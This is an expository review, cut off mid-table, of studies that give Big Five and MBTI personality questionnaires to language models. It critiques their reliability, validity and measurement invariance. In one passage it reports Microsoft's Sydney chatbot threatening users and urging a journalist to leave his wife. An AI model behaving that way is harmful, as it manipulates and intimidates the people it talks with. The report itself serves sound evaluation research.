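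The more basic complaint is that the Big Five has little theory behind it, so its traits describe how people differ but not why. Saying that Marta finishes her work because she is conscientious explains nothing if the evidence for her conscientiousness is that she finishes her work. Psychologists can partly avoid this circularity by showing that the score predicts something new, but broad traits predict single acts poorly. The Myers-Briggs Company alludes to this problem when it says that some personality models lack a theory. Jung's theory does offer an explanation, which is that each person has preferred ways of perceiving and judging that shape everything else. Its most distinctive prediction is that people fall into distinct types, and the evidence has mostly contradicted this.

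## What have Big Five tests of language models found?

Language models fine-tuned to follow instructions answer Big Five questionnaires consistently, and most describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and calm. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the fullest case that such answers can be reliable and valid. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, later published a revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025). The revision covers 18 models, the newest being a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

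### A population made of personas

The usual statistics need respondents who differ, so Serapio-García and colleagues had each model play many characters. They took 50 short self-descriptions from an existing collection of dialogues. One describes a roofer who played football in high school and has a beer after work, and another describes a nurse who loves to read and cook. In each prompt, they told the model to answer in a way that matched the description, introduced the questionnaire item with one of five phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and explained the answer scale in one of five wordings. The 50 descriptions, five introductions and five explanations make 1,250 combinations, and the team counted each as one respondent.

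Every simulated respondent took a 300-item version of the IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI, and 75 items from tests of mood, aggression, values and creativity, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. The team put each item in a separate prompt and recorded the answer the model gave the highest probability. This involved no random sampling, so all the variation between respondents came from the prompts. Every test used the same 1,250 combinations, so the team could check whether a character who scored high on one test also scored high on another.

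The 1,250 respondents come from 50 descriptions, each used for 25 respondents who differ only in the wording around the item. Two of the descriptions are near copies of others on the list, so the results rest on about 48 distinct descriptions. Significance tests that assume 1,250 independent respondents therefore overstate the certainty of the results.

Most of the descriptions also list jobs, hobbies and favourite foods rather than personality traits, though a few come close to describing a trait, such as one whose author is "usually very shy". The model has to guess, for example, how trusting or anxious a roofer with a truck would be, and a high alpha means that its guesses are consistent with one another.

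### Reliability and validity

Serapio-García and colleagues required each trait to score at least .70 on three related statistics, Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda-6 and McDonald's omega, because a single statistic can mislead. One model had omegas above .99 although its alphas ranged from −.55 to .67.

For convergent validity, the correlations between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait had to average at least .60. For discriminant validity, called divergent validity above, those correlations had to exceed the ones between different traits by an average of at least .40, ignoring plus and minus signs. A model can pass the first check and fail the second, as a small invented example shows.

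| Character | IPIP-NEO extraversion | BFI extraversion | BFI agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Nurse | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Student | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Editor | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI correlate at .98, which is excellent. But IPIP-NEO extraversion also correlates at .71 with BFI agreeableness, only .27 lower. The model has given these characters a general pleasantness that raises both traits, and the extraversion score partly measures that pleasantness.

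The real results varied greatly between models. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A base model has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

| Model | Training | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Same-trait correlation | Different-trait correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −.55 to .67 | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
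| Llama 2 70B | Base | −.63 to .07 | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | .29 to .53 | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | .76 to .85 | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | .81 to .93 | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | .75 to .93 | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .84 to .96 | .87 | .46 | .41 |
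| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .95 to .98 | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .88 to .95 | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .95 to .97 | .90 | .42 | .48 |

Instruction tuning made a larger difference than model size. All six base models failed, including one with 70 billion parameters, while an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion had acceptable alphas. Negative alphas arise when scores on items that should rise together move in opposite directions. This can happen when a respondent ignores the items' content and gives them all much the same answer, because scoring then flips the answers to reverse-keyed items.

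Among instruction-tuned models, results improved with size. The gap for Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM, rose from .23 at 8 billion parameters to .51 at 540 billion. Seven of the 12 instruction-tuned models reached both validity thresholds, though two of the seven are borderline. Serapio-García and colleagues report two different gaps for each of these two, .42 and .39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, and .43 and .38 for GPT-4o mini.

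The alphas of the best models are higher than those in the NEO's manual, which range from .86 to .92 for people. This is partly because the test is long: with 60 items per trait, an average correlation of .24 between items gives an alpha of .95, while the same correlation across eight items would give about .72. But the team found broadly similar reliability on the much shorter BFI, so length does not fully explain the high alphas. A character that a model has invented from four sentences may also be more consistent than a person.

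The correlations between different traits are less reassuring. They average around .4 even for the best models, so the simulated characters' traits overlap a good deal. The five-factor structure found in people may therefore not hold in models, a possibility the team explored only cautiously.

To test criterion validity, the team checked whether the scores related to other measures as they do in people. Extraverted people, for instance, report more positive moods, and agreeable people are less aggressive. The instruction-tuned models again generally did better than the base models. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement, .73 with valuing conformity and .59 with valuing security. Model size mattered less consistently. The smallest Llama 2-Chat model did better than the larger ones on the link between conscientiousness and valuing achievement.

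All 11 of these outside measures were also questionnaires, answered by the same model playing the same characters. A model trained on a lot of text about people could reproduce the known correlations without having any of the traits. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest this when they attribute the results to the abilities that help models follow instructions and understand language. On this reading, the improvement from base to instruction-tuned models largely reflects better role-playing.

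### Changing the scores with a prompt

The team next tried to set a model's traits. They took 104 adjectives that mark the high and low ends of the Big Five, mostly from Goldberg's research, and combined them with qualifiers to make nine levels of each trait. At level 4 for extraversion, a character was "a bit introverted", "a bit silent" and "a bit timid". At level 7 it was "extraverted", "talkative" and "bold", and level 9 added "extremely" to these adjectives. Combining the nine levels of five traits with the 50 descriptions gave 2,250 prompts, and a model took the IPIP-NEO once with each prompt.

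Scores followed the prompts closely. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the rank correlation between the requested trait level and the resulting score averaged at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the full length of the scale. Smaller models responded less, and Mistral 7B Instruct's median scores moved by an average of only 0.78 points between the lowest and highest levels.

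Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one at a time. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average, but Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score moved only from 2.88 to 3.52, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was the only trait being set.

These experiments show that large models can apply the Big Five vocabulary with some precision. They are weaker evidence that the questionnaire measures a disposition, because the adjectives in the prompts and the questionnaire items describe the same things. A model told that it is extremely talkative can agree that it is the life of the party just by understanding what the words mean.

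Serapio-García and colleagues therefore had four models write social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts they had used with the questionnaires, and rated the posts with a program that estimates personality from writing. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. When Flan-PaLM 540B was prompted to be highly neurotic, its posts often contained "hate", "depressed" and "stressed". When it was prompted to have very low neuroticism, they often contained "happy" and "relaxing".

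The comparison with people favors the models because the prompt that told a model it was extremely anxious shaped both its questionnaire answers and its posts, and people don't write their posts from a list of adjectives. Some of what the team found in the posts may also have come from the prompts. Low-openness posts expressed conservative political views, which the team took as a possible sign of bias in the training data, but their own list of low-openness adjectives included "socially conservative".

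The result shows that a persona prompt has consistent effects across two quite different tasks, but not whether a model's score without a persona reflects its ordinary behaviour. Serapio-García himself cautioned, in St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts.

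### The default profile

Without a persona, assistants tend to give similar answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI-44 to three OpenAI models 20 times each and compared the averages with published human scores. Scores are on the 1-to-5 scale, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
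|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

All three models scored above the human average on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and well below it on neuroticism. But two of them scored close to the average on extraversion.

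GPT-5 scores 1.6 human standard deviations above the mean on conscientiousness, which is higher than about 94% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Its agreeableness is higher than about 80% of people's, and its neuroticism is lower than about 85%. Taken one trait at a time, these are the scores of a rather well-adjusted person, and many people would match them.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable profile, because the models' standard deviations are much smaller than the human ones. But the human figures measure differences between people, while the models' figures measure how much one respondent's scores vary over repeated tests. A fairer comparison is with one person retaking the test, whose scores would have a standard deviation of roughly SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the spread between people and r is the retest correlation. With the human spread of 0.73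 for conscientiousness and a retest correlation of .80, typical of the NEO over three months, that comes to 0.33. The models' figures run from 0.11 to 0.39, so the models are about as steady as a person or somewhat steadier. The comparison also favors the models, because repeated runs under one fixed set-up leave no time for anything to change.

A University of Mainz study, published in Scientific Reports in November 2026, found much the same profile with models from several developers and in another language. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes how the psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared seven models with 70 people, all answering in German. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama-3, Orca 2 and Phi-3. Each model answered ten times, and its profile stayed fairly stable. On average, the models scored higher than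 the people on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

The Mainz team also asked open questions about interests, hopes for the future and typical behaviour under stress. Ten people then rated the author's personality for each of the 140 resulting texts. They tended to rate the models higher than the human authors on every trait examined, most of all on emotional stability. The profile therefore doesn't come only from how models use a five-point scale, but the texts are still self-descriptions. The raters could also tell human from machine texts 83% of the time, and people may well judge an author calm if they suspect it is a machine.

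*Human Traits in Artificial Minds*, an earlier systematic review of seven studies from 2019 to 2025, also concluded that instruction-tuned models produce consistent, mostly prosocial and emotionally stable profiles. Some of the pattern appears even when models play characters. In Serapio-García and colleagues' simulated populations, the median BFI agreeableness score rose from 3.33 for the smallest Flan-PaLM to 3.89 for the largest, while neuroticism fell from 2.75 to 2.38. Their IPIP-NEO scores changed less with size, so the strength of the trend depends on the questionnaire.

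Sakai and colleagues suggest that the models learned socially desirable ways of answering from their training data. They also suggest that GPT-5's higher conscientiousness score may reflect its lower rate of factual errors. The evidence for this is weak, because the study compares only three models from one company and a model's self-ratings may not match its behavior.

Researchers disagree about how much models differ from one another and how stable their results are. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave the BFI-2 to six models and found significant differences on four of the five traits. Neuroticism and extraversion scores also shifted with temperature. Sakai and colleagues found that temperature changed the spread of the scores but barely changed the averages. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*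 describes an earlier study in which Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered more consistently over time than GPT-4 and Gemini did.

The test is less useful for choosing between assistants when they share a profile. The three OpenAI models differ by only 0.03 points on agreeableness, much less than each model's score varies between runs. But GPT-5 differs from the other two by more than half a point on conscientiousness.

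### What an evaluator gets from a Big Five test

The most practical advantages of a Big Five test require no theory of what is inside a model. Several of the questionnaires are free for research, so others can repeat a test exactly. Continuous scores also show small changes. A test that recorded only which side of the midpoint each model was on would miss the rise in conscientiousness from 4.12 to 4.69 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Such scores let an evaluator notice that a new version answers differently, even if she doesn't know what the difference means. To say that GPT-5 *is* more conscientious, she must also assume measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in both models.

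Facets could be more useful than the broad traits, because developers rarely want an assistant to be high or low on everything a trait covers. In the IPIP-NEO, agreeableness includes both trust and morality, which covers honesty. A developer might want an assistant to be honest with its users without believing everything they tell it, and a single agreeableness score can't show whether it does both. However, the reliability results above are for the five broad traits, so an evaluator who reports a model's trust score assumes that the narrower scales work equally well.

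The Big Five's neuroticism scale covers emotional volatility, which the MBTI's four letters leave out. Developers have reason to watch for it. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users and urged a journalist to leave his wife, and St John's College cites Sydney as an example of what can go wrong. But a low neuroticism score is reassuring only if a model that describes itself as calm also stays calm in a long, hostile conversation. The social media experiment can't show whether models do this, because each post was a single reply to a prompt that spelled out the desired trait.

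The Big Five's greatest attraction is the large body of research on how its traits relate to people's health, work and relationships, but this is also its hardest advantage to carry over to language models. An evaluator would like to infer from a high conscientiousness score that a model will finish tasks carefully. That inference is justified only if the score means the same thing in a model as in a person, and if it predicts what the model does when no prompt has assigned it a personality. None of the results above establishes either condition, and even ranking GPT-5 above 94% of people on conscientiousness assumes the first.

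## What happens when language models take the MBTI, alone or beside a Big Five test?

Language models complete MBTI-style tests as readily as Big Five inventories, but the four letters they receive differ between studies and sometimes between runs of the same test. When researchers have given the same models both kinds of test, the results have agreed on some scales and conflicted on others. Much, but not all, of the inconsistency comes from reducing scores to letters.

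### The first argued case for the MBTI

In *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (2023), the ByteDance researchers Pan and Zeng proposed using the MBTI to evaluate language models. They used 93 two-option items, the same number as in Form M, and scored them by an unofficial website's rules. For each item, they recorded whichever of "A" or "B" was more likely to be the model's next token. GPT-4 refused to answer some items because it said it had no personality, and they left those out.

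| Model | Type | E : I | S : N | T : F | J : P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ENTJ | 12 : 9 | 6 : 21 | 15 : 8 | 12 : 10 |
| GPT-4 | INTJ | 5 : 10 | 9 : 16 | 15 : 7 | 14 : 4 |
| Bloom 7B | ISTJ | 8 : 13 | 14 : 12 | 13 : 11 | 12 : 10 |
| Baichuan 7B | ENFP | 15 : 6 | 13 : 14 | 10 : 13 | 9 : 13 |
| Baichuan 13B | INFP | 9 : 12 | 12 : 15 | 11 : 12 | 11 : 11 |
| OpenLlama 7B | INFJ | 10 : 11 | 10 : 16 | 9 : 15 | 14 : 8 |

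Pan and Zeng concluded that different models have different personality types, which match their styles. The counts support this for only some of the models. Answering every item by coin toss would usually give a result within two or three answers of an even split, and all four of Bloom's scores and all four of Baichuan 13B's are that close. Baichuan 13B was labeled P (perceiving) on a tie between J and P answers. The four smaller models are also base models, and Serapio-García and colleagues found base models' Big Five scores unreliable.

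The prompting experiments fit this reading. Pan and Zeng told Bloom that it was outgoing, imaginative and spontaneous, and its type changed from ISTJ to INTP because one sensing–intuition answer and two judging–perceiving answers changed. Its count of extraverted answers stayed at 8. Baichuan 7B remained an ENFP after they described it as highly introverted, practical and fond of planning. Showing these models three sample questions with answers had equally little effect. A role description had a strong effect on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its count of extraverted answers fell from 12 to 1, and its type changed to INFP.

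They also trained Bloom and OpenLlama further on three collections of Chinese text: Wikipedia articles, questions with answers, and exam problems, mostly mathematical. Several types changed, usually because of one or two answers. For instance, Bloom became an "INFP" after training on questions and answers, but it had tied on three of the four scales, and the scoring rules turned the ties into N, F and P.

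### Do thinking and judging answers track ability?

Pan and Zeng call the MBTI pseudo-science, but point out that companies and individuals still use it as a "rough tool" for hiring and choosing careers. They suggest that it could be a rough indicator for models too. The comparison with hiring doesn't help their case much, since the test's publisher says that nobody should use it to hire staff.

They also claim that two of the scales measure how capable a model is. They describe the thinking score as a crucial indicator of proficiency and expect models with higher judging scores to be better at planning. They found no pattern in extraversion–introversion or sensing–intuition. They suggest that INTJ, GPT-4's type, may be the best type for a machine that serves people.

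GPT-4 answered only 80 of the 93 items, so shares are a fairer comparison than counts.

| Model | Thinking answers | Judging answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68% | 78% |
| ChatGPT | 65% | 55% |
| Bloom 7B | 54% | 55% |
| Baichuan 13B | 48% | 50% |
| Baichuan 7B | 43% | 41% |
| OpenLlama 7B | 38% | 64% |

The two most capable models gave the largest shares of thinking answers. But unlike the other four, both were tuned to follow instructions and come from OpenAI, so a comparison of these six models can't establish that ability is the reason. For the claim about judging, Pan and Zeng compared only GPT-4 with ChatGPT. Their own data contradict it, because OpenLlama, a small base model, gave a larger share of judging answers than ChatGPT did.

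The training experiment doesn't support the claim. Pan and Zeng stress that training on exam problems raised the number of thinking answers, from 13 to 15 for Bloom and from 9 to 10 for OpenLlama. But OpenLlama's number rose more after training on Wikipedia, to 11, and on question-and-answer text that included advice about love, to 12. Exam problems also cut OpenLlama's judging answers from 14 to 10, which on their interpretation would mean that training on mathematics had made it worse at planning. An evaluator can test whether a model can reason or plan by giving it problems to solve instead.

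In the same year, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues reported a different type for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT an ENFJ, Bard an ISTJ* (Bard was Google's chatbot at the time). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* that Huang's team later found the results hard to replicate.

### How a letter changes when the model doesn't

Some of this disagreement is what one should expect from a test that reports letters. Suppose a model picks the extraverted option 55% of the time on each of 21 items, the number on the extraversion–introversion scale of the 93-item test. Suppose too that its answers are independent of one another, which is most plausible when each item gets its own conversation. (The AI Psychometrics Lab, a platform that gives models a Big Five test and the OEJTS, among others, uses this method and repeats each item.) Under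 a simple majority rule, the model gets an E if it picks at least 11 extraverted options. The chance that it picks exactly k of them is

C(21, k) × .55^k × .45^(21 − k),

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 21. Adding up these chances for every k from 11 to 21 gives .68, so the model is an E in about 68% of runs and an I in the other 32%. Two runs agree if both give E, which has a probability of .68 × .68 = .46, or if both give I, which has a probability of .32 × .32 = .10. They therefore agree only about 56% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses, although the model's underlying tendency never changed.

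| Chance of the extraverted option on each item | Runs that give E | Two runs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 68% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 71% |
| 70% | 97% | 95% |

If all four scales were as evenly balanced as the one in the example, two runs would give the same four-letter type only about 10% of the time. People near the middle of a scale also change letters on a retest, but their answers may really have changed, while the runs in this example differ only through random sampling.

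Reporting percentages recovers most of the information that the letter omits. If the model picks the extraverted option 55% of the time, a single run of 21 items estimates that percentage with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Pooling 15 runs reduces the error to about 3 points, and 100 runs to about 1. A result of "55% extraverted, give or take 3 points" shows that the model is close to balanced and that a switch from E to I on the next run would not be surprising. It also distinguishes the model from one that picks the extraverted option 90% of the time, which would get the same letter.

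Taking the most common letter over many runs would hide that difference, and so would always recording the likelier answer, as Pan and Zeng did. Their method gives the same result every time, but a model that leaned 55% towards extraversion on every item would score 21 to 0. Reporting percentages still wouldn't supply the missing neuroticism score.

### Types from a website and from written answers

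Later researchers have continued to report four-letter MBTI types. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how quantization affects a model's type. Quantization compresses a model by storing the numbers inside it at lower precision, so that it fits in less memory. The team tested six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each at full (16-bit) precision, in two 4-bit versions and in a 2-bit version. Each version rated 60 statements from the 16Personalities website on a seven-step scale, and the team recorded its most probable answer to each.

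Of the 24 results, 19 were ENFJ and five were ENTJ. Fu and colleagues suggest that ENFJ reflects the warm, supportive style that developers train into assistants. The mapping between the two frameworks supports this, because an ENFJ roughly matches the default Big Five profile apart from the E. This resemblance is expected because the website's scales are reworked Big Five traits.

Fu and colleagues conclude that quantization largely preserves a model's type, yet three of the six models switched between feeling (F) and thinking (T) at some level of precision. The type letters alone don't show whether a model's score moved a lot or only slightly across the midpoint. The results also don't support treating T as a sign of ability. At full precision, the smaller Qwen model was a T and the much larger one an F, while the Mistral models showed the reverse.

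Eleven of the 60 statements belong to the website's fifth scale, which covers worry and self-doubt with statements such as "You often feel overwhelmed." The reported types have only four letters, so they omit this scale, the one closest to neuroticism.

Fu and colleagues also examined how Llama 3.1 8B arrives at its answers as it processes text through 32 layers in sequence. In roughly the first 21 layers, neighbouring answers had similar probabilities, and one answer became clearly more probable than the rest only in later layers. The team then increased one intermediate layer's influence on the final answer, and the model's type shifted through several other types. But they weighted the intermediate layer at least five times as heavily as the final one, so these shifts are weak evidence of how stable the type is in ordinary use.

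All these types rest on a model's description of itself. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, instead had a model, Claude Opus 4.1, assign letters to the written answers of 18 models, itself included. Each letter depended on a single answer:

- **E or I:** The model explained what a transformer is in machine learning. A chatty answer with analogies counted as extraverted, and a dense technical one as introverted.
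- **S or N:** It summarised the key events of the Apollo 11 mission. A factual list in order of time counted as sensing, and a discussion of the mission's meaning as intuitive.
- **T or F:** It decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians. A decision from principle counted as thinking, and a focus on the horror of the choice as feeling.
- **J or P:** It planned three days in an unfamiliar city. A daily itinerary counted as judging, and a flexible list of options as perceiving.

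Of the 18 models, eleven came out as ISTJ, five as ESTJ, one as ISFJ and one as ESTP. Pei and colleagues suspect that developers reward clear, logical and decisive answers during training, which produces a default "STJ" persona. This is plausible, but they can't establish it with these prompts. Anyone would probably list the key events of a space mission in order if asked to summarise them, and write an itinerary if asked for a three-day travel plan. All 18 models got an S, which may be due more to the prompts than to the models.

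Judging what a model writes is still sensible, because evaluators usually care more about a model's answers to users than about its self-description. But these four answers measure something different from the questionnaires. Pei and colleagues classified Qwen2.5-14B as an ISTJ, while Fu and colleagues classified it, at full precision, as an ENTJ. A model that explains transformers tersely may still agree on a questionnaire that it makes friends easily, so neither result shows that the other is wrong.

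Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui (2026), in *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, describe a more careful version of this approach by Song and colleagues. Song's team trained a separate model to predict MBTI types from text and applied it to social media posts and replies written by language models. The predicted type depended on the task. For example, a model might be classified as ENTJ from its posts and INTP from its replies. People's types stayed consistent across the two, which makes it less likely that the difference between posts and replies alone explains the change in the models' types. The results suggest that a type assigned to a model from one kind of writing may not carry over to another.

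### The same models on both tests

Studies use different models and prompts, so comparing an MBTI result from one study with a Big Five result from another proves little. A better check is to give both tests to the same models. If the scores mean the same thing in models as in people, the two extraversion scores should agree closely, with weaker agreement for the other three pairs of scales.

Tshimula and colleagues report that La Cava and Tagarelli did this with 12 agents built on open models and found that each had a distinct personality. Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, published scores that allow a direct comparison. In April 2024 they gave the OEJTS and a Big Five test to four models, 15 times each, starting a new chat for every test. They removed the neutral option, leaving four choices from "strongly agree" to "strongly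 disagree". They left out ChatGPT-4 because it kept replying that it had no emotions or personality.

Each cell below shows the percentage of the 15 runs that gave the letter, followed by the mean score on the matching Big Five trait. No trait mean is above 97.1.

| Model | E / extraversion | N / openness | F / agreeableness | J / conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 53% / 51.2 | 53% / 91.4 | 7% / 93.0 | 100% / 93.3 |
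| Claude 3 Opus | 0% / 73.5 | 100% / 92.9 | 0% / 94.1 | 100% / 97.1 |
| Gemini Advanced | 13% / 42.5 | 40% / 87.1 | 53% / 68.7 | 93% / 82.6 |
| Grok | 40% / 68.4 | 60% / 95.0 | 53% / 93.1 | 67% / 90.3 |

The OEJTS and Big Five results conflict most clearly on extraversion. Claude 3 Opus came out as an introvert in all 15 runs of the OEJTS but had the highest extraversion score of the four models on the Big Five test. Feeling and agreeableness don't match either, since Gemini Advanced tied for the most F (feeling) results but was by far the least agreeable. The other two pairs fit somewhat better. Gemini Advanced was lowest on both intuition and openness, and the two models that always got a J (judging) also had the highest conscientiousness scores.

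Part of the mismatch may come from the set-up, because Heston and Gillette replaced the OEJTS's usual pairs of opposed phrases with levels of agreement. Claude's extraversion score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22.1, but random variation is unlikely to explain why all 15 results were introverted. Heston and Gillette acknowledge the mismatch between the tests and suggest that measures designed for humans may not suit artificial systems.

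Their study is about mental health care, and they suggest that an introverted profile may better support empathic listening. A clinic that followed this suggestion would favour Claude 3 Opus based on its OEJTS result but avoid it based on its Big Five result.

The letters were stable for some models and not for others. Claude was an INTJ in every run, while ChatGPT-3.5 got its most common type, ENTJ, in only seven of 15. It was an E in eight runs and an I in seven, so calling it an extravert means almost nothing. Heston and Gillette report that Gemini was an INFJ in nine runs, but they also report that it was an S in 60% of runs, which leaves only six in which it could have been an N. The letters could not capture the variation in Grok's emotional stability score on the Big Five test, which had a standard deviation of 20.4, against 6.1 or less for the other three models. For a mental health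 application, that variation is probably more useful to know about than any of the four letters.

### A hundred runs on each test

Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, giving four models Chinese versions of the BFI-2 and a 93-item MBTI 100 times each. They also gave both tests to 60 people twice, two weeks apart. The people's scores were about equally stable on both tests, with retest correlations of .76 to .90 for the BFI-2 and .77 to .90 for the MBTI. This is useful evidence that the MBTI's continuous scores are stable, and it comes from researchers unconnected with the test's publisher.

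Wang and colleagues' figures don't show that the models were much less stable than the people, although they conclude this. They measured people's stability by the correlation between two sittings, and models' by the variance of 100 runs. Converting the correlations as for GPT-5 above, with the same human spreads, gives a person's conscientiousness score an expected standard deviation of about 0.30 on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o. Even the least stable result on the original BFI-2, Llama 3.1 8B's neuroticism score, had a standard deviation of 0.29, close to the 0.27 expected of a person.

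This comparison is rough because the human spreads come from another sample, and it covers only repeated runs of one fixed questionnaire. It is also unclear why the models' results varied. Wang and colleagues write that they fixed the random seeds (the starting values for the software's random choices). Doing so should normally make repeated runs nearly identical.

The table below shows how far the two profiles agreed. The Big Five scores run from 1 to 5. Each percentage is the share of MBTI items answered toward the letter that the scale counts, so a figure near 50% means the answers were split almost evenly between the two letters.

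| Model | Extraversion / E–I | Openness / S–N | Agreeableness / T–F | Conscientiousness / J–P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.87 / 47% | 4.29 / 87% | 4.83 / 52% | 4.70 / 85% |
| GPT-4o | 3.36 / 43% | 4.18 / 53% | 4.75 / 60% | 4.59 / 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.98 / 46% | 3.51 / 51% | 3.39 / 47% | 2.96 / 63% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 3.16 / 52% | 3.29 / 58% | 3.19 / 44% | 3.22 / 46% |

Extraversion again fails to match, since the models' Big Five scores differ by almost a full point but all four split the E–I items nearly evenly. DeepSeek and GPT-4o have similar openness scores but very different results on sensing–intuition. Conscientiousness and judging–perceiving agree best if the judging–perceiving scale counts judging answers, because the two large models then score well above the two small ones on both. That would support Pan and Zeng's idea that capable models give more judging answers,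 and more strongly than their own data do. It would fit equally well with large models describing themselves as more conscientious, whether or not they plan better.

These scores also show that letters change between runs in practice. If DeepSeek's E–I scores follow a bell curve, with their mean of 9.82 out of 21 and standard deviation of 1.85, they would fall below the midpoint in about 64% of runs. Two runs would then give the same letter about 54% of the time, compared with about 51% for ChatGLM3-6B, 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for GPT-4o. The scores vary less than in the invented example, probably because a model answers some items the same way every time and varies only on others. DeepSeek's judging–perceiving letter would almost never change, because its average score is so far from the midpoint.

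The two tests may diverge partly because their answer formats differ. DeepSeek and GPT-4o score close to the maximum of 5 for agreeableness on the BFI-2, yet their thinking–feeling answers on the MBTI are fairly evenly split. On the BFI-2's agreement scale, a model can accept every flattering statement and reject every unflattering one, whereas MBTI items offer a choice between two respectable options, such as the words "determined" and "enthusiastic". Some of the gap would exist in people too, since agreeableness and feeling are only moderately correlated. But if the answer format explains the rest, the MBTI's advantage comes from its forced-choice items rather than its four-letter types, and a Big Five test could use such items too.

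## Do Big Five scores mean the same thing in a model as in a person?

On present evidence, Big Five scores do not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. When researchers count each language model as one respondent, most of the five traits merge into one, and the differences between models come largely from how they use the answer scale. The results look better when one model plays many characters, but they then describe the characters rather than the model. Nobody appears to have run the same checks on the MBTI.

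### Why validity does not travel with a questionnaire

Psychologists validate a test only for a particular use in a particular population. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, is informative about 17-year-olds, but a seven-year-old's score would mostly show that she hadn't studied algebra yet. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a similar example to argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI systems with human tests. They also imagine a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

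The evidence for the BFI-2 comes from people. Soto and John chose its items based on how people's answers vary, and a score gets its meaning from comparison with human averages. The scoring formula will still produce five numbers from any completed form, including one completed by a language model.

Even a humanlike result proves little. In one human reference sample, average scores on the BFI-2's five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Half of each trait's items are reverse-scored, so a model that answered 4 to every item would score 3.0 on every trait and look like a fairly average person. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues add that such comparisons can hardly fail, because researchers can call a model humanlike if its averages match people's and say it has a different personality if they don't.

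In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) propose using standard inventories to diagnose traits that models acquire, "metaphorically speaking", from their training text. On this view, a model's agreeableness need not be the same as a person's. But the items of a scale must still measure something in common when models answer them, and researchers can check that with the same statistics they use for people's answers.

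### Measurement invariance, step by step

Psychologists usually describe the link between a trait and the answer to an item with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The BFI-2 item "Is respectful, treats others with respect" measures agreeableness. If people of average agreeableness answer 3.8, and each additional standard deviation of agreeableness raises the answer by 0.6, then the item's intercept is 3.8 and its loading is 0.6. Measurement invariance requires the intercept and loading to be the same for models as for people.

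To test whether Big Five scores mean the same thing in a model as in a person, researchers add one condition at a time. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025), a study of household conservation, describes the usual sequence.

| Step | What must match in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
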